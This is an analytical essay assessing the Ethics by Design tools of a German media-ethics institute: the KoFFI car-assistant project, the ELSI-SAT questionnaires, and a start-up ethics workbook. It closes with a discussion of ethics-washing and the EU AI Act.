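Rainer Erbach of Bosch, the project's coordinator, said in a press release distributed by idw during the project that the partners took ethical, legal and social issues into account when designing the prototypes. The best evidence of this is that, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, the partners worked with ethicists and legal scholars in Stuttgart and used simulations to decide when the guardian angel should intervene. Marcel Woide, a project member from Ulm, explained that KoFFI lets drivers reject any suggestion from the car unless an accident is imminent. This rule fits what people in the simulator wanted, though Woide does not attribute it to that study. He also does not describe the timing of interventions before and after the ethicists gave their advice, so readers cannot tell from his account what the ethicists changed.

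The spoken explanations are a clearer case of a design decision, but the engineers had their own reasons for adding them. In simulated fog, eight out of ten drivers broke off overtaking if the car did not explain what it was doing. The partners therefore gave the assistant a speech system, and the car may well be better for it. Ethicists would call this transparency, but the engineers might have added speech for usability even without any ethicists in the project.

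The evidence on privacy is more limited. On a project poster, Grimm and Mönig show two interfaces that let people control their own data. They call these examples of possible designs developed in KoFFI, but do not say whether any prototype included them. The project did use steering-wheel buttons that drivers held down to hand over control. The code cites these as a precedent for a microphone button, but does not mention anyone building one.

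The poster also lists the value matrix among the results, under the name Smart Mobility Matrix. Mönig and colleagues mention its revision as one of the ways KoFFI put Ethics by Design into practice. Neither the poster nor the later book describes which values the matrix contained or what the team changed, though the book refers to two chapters from 2020 for these details. The revision suggests that the team learned something during the project. Evidence that the car changed too would be a requirement the engineers added or a design they dropped because of the matrix.

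The team is most confident that the project raised awareness. Grimm and Mönig report that all the partners became more sensitive to ethical questions and that the ethicists came to understand the technology better. The poster calls KoFFI "ethical by design". Greater awareness is plausible after three years of regular discussion, but these reports don't measure it, and they were written by people who took part in the project. Mönig, one of those participants, later called KoFFI a success because the partners exchanged ideas, added ethical questions to their studies and revised the matrix. These reasons all describe the process. The record shows little change to the car itself beyond the guardian angel's timing.

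Grimm lists other fields in which the institute has applied the approach, including robots in public space, generative AI in the media, security technology and digital citizen participation. Her chapter in Mönig and colleagues does not name the projects on robots and generative AI or report their findings, so the list does not show how well the approach worked.

### The people involved

Grimm ends the same chapter with what she considers the greatest obstacle, the human factor. By this she means the attitudes, characters and skills of the people responsible for a project, their social and professional roles, and the way they talk to each other. In her experience, this obstacle often cannot be overcome, and she writes that disagreements about universal values, surveys and ethical theories are insignificant by comparison.

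Grimm distinguishes this problem from gaps in knowledge, which writers on interdisciplinary research already discuss at length. An engineer and an ethicist may, for example, mean different things by "autonomy". A shared glossary could fix that in an hour, but it will not help if the engineer regards every question from the ethicist as interference. Grimm therefore calls for an ethics of communication and for training in interdisciplinary work.

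KoFFI offers some support for her view. The code advises ethics committees to avoid seeming like an "ethics police" or an "ethics nanny". Kuhnert and Mönig also told their audience that guidelines should not be obstacles to research and development. Ethicists say such things when they have met with suspicion or expect to.

Most of the team's proposed remedies, however, deal with other problems. On the poster, Grimm and Mönig ask for more technical training for ethicists and more ethical training for engineers, which would address a lack of knowledge. They also want ethicists to have a permanent place in development, and a discussion of sanctions for unethical conduct. In the code, they warn against lobbying that waters down ethical standards and ask whether a firm could publish its source code without harming its business. Apart from the training, these are questions of power and money. Even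 an engineer with an exemplary attitude cannot decide alone to keep voice data out of the cloud if the company's business depends on having it there.

Project reports are a poor source of evidence about personal conflict, because partners who share public funding have an incentive to describe their cooperation as good. Grimm may know of many quarrels that nobody wrote down. But she gives no example in her chapter, and KoFFI supports only the weaker claim that roles and communication matter alongside knowledge and commercial interests. Narrative interviews, her own method, would be well suited to finding out more. The engineers could describe a design decision on which they and the ethicists disagreed, and their stories might show whether personalities or the budget determined the outcome.

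## What has the institute made for research teams and start-ups?

In KoFFI, ethicists worked beside the engineers for about three years. Few projects can count on that much help, but the institute has also produced two pieces of software for researchers and a workbook for start-ups, which teams can use by themselves. In her chapter in Mönig and colleagues, Grimm says an advantage of the software is that it is openly accessible and takes little effort to use, so research teams have few reasons to avoid it.

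### ELSI-SAT

The first tool is called ELSI-SAT, short for "ELSI Screening and Assessment Tool". Grimm, Keber and their colleague Simon Wiest developed it between April 2019 and October 2020 with funding from the federal research ministry. It is for researchers applying for funds to study how people interact with technology. Grimm hoped it would make their applications more thorough and quicker to write. According to the project page, Hochschule der Medien's *ELSI-SAT*, the developers also wanted to explore when a project needs its own specialists in ethics and law, and when an outside body such as an ethics committee can handle these questions.

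Applicants answer 57 questions in a guided dialogue. Some answers trigger further questions, so a team that plans to film people at home might have to explain how it will obtain their consent. Applicants can save their work and return to it as the project develops. The questions are divided into a general part on the project's background, a legal part on data protection and an ethical part on values. To choose the values, the developers analysed 53 guidelines on AI and human-technology interaction, extracted the values and their meanings, and grouped them under care, avoidance of harm, autonomy, justice and transparency.

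Privacy is not among these five values, because the software covers it as a legal matter in the part on data protection. This has some merit, since a team needs to know exactly what data protection law requires and faces penalties for breaking it. But a project can be lawful and still intrude on people, as a constantly listening car might. A team might still notice the problem when considering autonomy, though the categories don't prompt it to. Grimm's later list of ten values does include privacy.

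At the end, applicants see charts and a traffic light for the risk in each category. The software also produces a document that records the questions and answers and rates how complete the answers are, how deeply the team has reflected, how great the risks are and how well the team has addressed them. Applicants can attach this document to their application.

Grimm does not explain how the software measures depth of reflection. The ratings also depend entirely on what applicants write about their own project when they are applying for money. A team that knew which answers turn the light green could improve its rating without changing its plans. Oddly, the institute was building this tool while Grimm was co-writing the KoFFI-Code, which deliberately has no score. She could reply that a traffic light measures risk, and that one can estimate how likely a project is to cause harm without grading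 its morals. That would justify rating risks, but hardly rating reflection.

The only result Grimm reports from the evaluation of this first tool is that users were open to an instrument that gives them useful suggestions for thinking about ethics and law. She does not say how many people took part or what the evaluators asked them. Many researchers would say yes to useful suggestions, since saying so commits them to nothing. Still, the result helps to explain what the institute did next, because a red light shows a team that it has a problem but gives it little idea of what to do.

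### ELSI-SAT Health & Care

The second tool is for research in medicine, health care and nursing. The institute developed it with the University of Bonn from October 2021 to August 2023, according to *Automated Tool for Ethical, Legal and Social Aspects of Research in Health*, the project page of Bonn's Center for Life Ethics. Medical ethicists and usability specialists joined the team. Their questions included who is responsible when doctors use AI to make a diagnosis, and how to keep the health system just.

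Grimm writes that this tool puts reflection and inspiration ahead of screening and assessment. In *Medien*, Grimm, Pechlaner and Zöllner introduce Jan Mehlich's contribution to their 2023 volume. They report that Mehlich, who coordinated the ethics work in Bonn, asks users to treat the tool as an aid to learning instead of a test. The developers found that they had to tell people on the start page what to expect, because someone who wants a verdict on a project will be frustrated by a reading list.

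The tool has four modules, which a team can use in any order:

- In the value reflection, researchers place values on a target to show how central each one is to their project. They can read explanations, make notes and add values of their own.
- The ELSI profile is a questionnaire with 37 questions that shows which kinds of implications the project may have.
- The ELSI cards explain these implications and illustrate them with cases and problems from practice.
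- In the project reflection, the team works through guiding questions in four steps and decides what to do differently in its own project.

The profile covers ten fields. Five concern the health system and society at large: health policy and regulation, economic factors, medical professions and the labour market, the environment, and society. The other five are closer to the individual: data, personal integrity, the relationship between patient and professional, professional conduct, and individual needs.

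The 37 questions are about the technology, not its ethics, so developers who have never thought about the relationship between doctors and patients can still say whether their product sends messages to a doctor. For each answer, the software gives a field two points if an implication is probable, one if it is possible and none if the risk is very low. It then adds up each field's points.

The medicine reminder from earlier is used here as an example. The three questions and all the points in the table are invented, and only three of the ten fields appear.

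| Question and answer | Data | Patient and professional | Professions and labour market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the app record when patients take their tablets? Yes. | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it alert the doctor? Yes, after every missed dose. | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Does it do work that staff do now? Partly. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **4** | **2** |

The team would therefore start with the cards on data and on patients and professionals. The totals are a rough guide because three possible implications add up to more than one probable implication, and a field that comes up in many questions can collect more points than one that comes up once. Grimm mentions no correction for this. A serious environmental problem that depends on a single answer could end up near the bottom of the profile.

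A low total doesn't mean a better design, either. If the developers removed the alert, the second row would contain only zeros and the totals would fall to two, two and one, but nobody would notice that the man had quietly stopped taking his blood thinner. Such faults are tolerable when the team uses the profile to decide what to read first. They would matter much more if a funding body used the totals to compare applications, which is a good reason for having moved away from assessment.

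The greater weakness is that a team can finish all four modules without talking to a patient. The stories on the cards are about other people's projects, so the developers of the reminder could not have learned from them about the woman who skips her water tablet before a long bus ride. In Grimm's full method, the software comes only after the interviews. But the software is by far the easiest part, and a busy research team may well use nothing else.

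### A compass for start-ups

The workbook grew out of a study of start-ups, and the Bavarian media regulator BLM (Bayerische Landeszentrale für neue Medien) funded that study. *Start up with Ethics* (Grimm, Keber and Müller, 2021) names the 18 firms that took part. They included the social app Jodel, the games developer Mimimi Productions, and firms in journalism, health media and software. Six were in the category "socializing and culture", and only one was in education.

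The researchers held narrative interviews, with single firms and with groups, in which founders told the story of how their company began. Researchers and founders then looked together for points in the story where someone had made an ethical decision, perhaps without noticing. In workshops, small groups also developed an invented "nanny app", an online childcare service. They played through its risks and opportunities from the viewpoints of the people it would affect, directly or indirectly, and shared their findings with the other groups. The exercise was meant to raise questions of privacy, safety and control.

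Conflicts in the founders' stories fell into five areas: data protection, limits on content, the team, customers and investors, and effects on the wider system. The founders thought that people should consider ethical questions while starting a company, or even before. They wanted expert advice, a way to keep the discussion going, and a method that fitted the planning tools they already used, such as the Business Model Canvas, a one-page chart of how a firm makes money. They would turn to start-up advisers and incubators for coaching, so Grimm concludes that the advisers need training too.

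The five areas of conflict come from the founders' accounts of actual events. Their wish for ethics to be considered early is an opinion, which they gave to researchers who advocate the same thing. The procedure that Grimm and colleagues outline even places an introduction to Ethics by Design before the discussion of training needs. The eighteen firms that took part may also care more about ethics than most. The study is a reasonable basis for designing a workbook, but it doesn't show how much demand there is for one.

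The researchers developed the SEC method, short for "Start-up with Ethics Compass", from the founders' experiences. They chose the image of a compass because it shows a direction without prescribing it. The 60-page workbook has nine worksheets and guidance on how much time to allow, and it follows a fictional firm that is building the nanny app. The six steps below use the same app, with invented details.

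1. **Core story.** The founders write a short account of their aims, motives and business idea. Theirs is about two parents who could not find a sitter at short notice. The nannies are barely in it, which is a first hint of an ethical question.
2. **Value profile.** The team records its values in a logbook and looks for conflicts among them. One founder puts safety first, while another, who used to work as a nanny, worries about surveillance. They then set a course with the actant model, which Grimm also uses in her five phases, and a map of values.
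3. **Meaning.** The founders describe the future they want to bring about and check whether it fits the core story. If they promise good care for every child, a service for well-off parents in a hurry is not enough.
4. **Networks.** The team lists everyone with a direct stake in the firm, and then looks for political, economic, social, technological, ecological and legal influences. A matrix shows how each party feels about the project and how much power it has.
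5. **Operations.** The founders compare what they do, or plan to do, with what they ought to do. They had planned a live camera in the living room, and now decide to drop it.
6. **Continuity.** The team keeps monitoring the service and plans for its end, including what happens to the nannies' ratings if the company closes.

The fifth step goes a little further than Grimm's five phases because it explicitly includes the question of what a company should not do. That question applies to individual operations, though, so the founders could drop the camera without asking whether the app should exist.

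The matrix in the fourth step is biased towards people with influence. An investor scores high and a two-year-old scores close to nothing, so a team that uses the matrix in the ordinary way, to decide whom to win over, will give the least attention to the person who most needs protection. Grimm intends it to prompt reflection on everyone involved. To use it that way, the founders would have to almost reverse the usual order and begin with those who have the least power.

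She also lets firms change the order. If some operations are fixed from the outset, the team has to derive its story of meaning from them. This is realistic, because many founders have signed contracts before they start a workbook. It is also risky, because founders whose contract already includes a camera may end up with a story that justifies it by explaining why parents need to watch.

### Who uses the tools, and with what effect?

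Searches turn up no user numbers for either version of ELSI-SAT, no independent evaluation and no product that a team changed because of it, though there may be users and changes that nobody has written about. Searches turn up little more about the workbook's use. Four years after it appeared, Grimm describes the study and the six steps in detail but names no start-up that has used them.

The strongest claims for the health tool come from its developers. Mehlich and Woopen (2025), in *From applied ethics to innovation practice*, present it as an example of their approach and conclude that it can reveal, analyse and control the ethical implications of design choices at an early stage. Grimm and Zöllner (2025), in *Ethik der Digitalisierung in Gesundheitswesen und Pflege*, describe ELSI research combined with such a tool as a kind of gold standard. In medicine, a gold standard is the best available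 test, against which researchers judge the others. The tool would have to do better than an alternative, such as an afternoon's consultation with an ethicist, to earn that name, and nobody seems to have compared them.

Limited use is a common problem in this field. *Navigating many voices*, an article on ethics in a project about poverty and debt, notes that value-sensitive design and related frameworks suit the varied settings of AI development better than abstract principles do, but that few people have adopted them. Such tools can still be tested for their effects. In *Ethics-by-Design Canvas*, Berney, Hardebolle and colleagues (2025) evaluated a chart for spotting ethical risks in digital projects with a sample of 26. Their results suggest that the chart is usable, makes people more aware of ethical problems and helps them find remedies, though the sample was small and they were testing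 their own tool.

Chemnitz University of Technology has found another way to get researchers to use its software. Since 2021, they have used it to write all their applications to the ethics committee, according to a press release on idw. They need the committee's approval anyway, so they use the software whether or not they are interested in ethics. The institute's tools depend on volunteers, who are likely to be the researchers and founders who need them least. A funding body could require ELSI-SAT in the same way, but applicants would then have more reason to write whatever gets a green light.

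### Voluntary ethics and the AI Act

Critics of voluntary ethics worry that a company may use ethical language as advertising, a practice known as ethics-washing, or that an industry may point to its voluntary efforts to argue that it needs no binding rules.

Grimm shares the first worry. In 2023, she and her co-editors mocked ethics that arrives after the design is finished as a fig leaf, or as the cream on top. But she also makes a commercial case for the workbook to founders. In the BLM press release *Kompass für werteorientiertes Handeln*, she says that start-ups can gain a "USP", a unique selling point, from a business model based on values. Mönig finds the same hope in European policy, where ethics is supposed to give AI "made in Europe" an advantage over American and Chinese products. This is a sensible way to interest founders who have little time or money, but it works only as long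 as customers notice the ethics and will pay for it. Parents might choose a nanny app because it protects their children's data, but few would choose it because it treats nannies fairly. A firm that wants only the selling point can also advertise its values without building them into its product.

Where ethics costs a company more than it earns, people need legal protection. For AI, the main law in Europe is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. Its bans, including one on AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, have applied since February 2025. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had duties since August 2025. Under the original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, the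 European Commission proposed postponing these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies can no longer rely on the original timetable.

High-risk uses under the AI Act include selecting people for jobs. If the nanny app used AI to rank nannies for parents, it might well count as high-risk. The founders would then have to manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, regardless of what they had written in their logbook of values. The SEC method includes legal influences in its fourth step, but a firm would make an expensive mistake if it merely noted the Act there as one of six influences.

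The Act also imposes few duties or none in many cases, and there the institute's tools do not compete with it. It largely exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, which is when researchers would use ELSI-SAT. Data protection law still applies to them. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk, as most are not. It does not cover a medicine reminder that uses no AI.

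There is no sign that anyone has used these tools to argue against legislation. The history of the Act even suggests that voluntary ethics can prepare the way for law. As Mönig recounts, the Act's ethical principles drew on the work of an expert group appointed by the Commission, and some versions of Ethics by Design date from the years when the Act was still under negotiation. But during those years companies could also publish principles and ignore them without penalty under the Act, and a nanny with an unfair ranking cannot enforce a start-up's compass in court. Each postponement of the rules for high-risk systems prolongs this situation for the people those systems assess.
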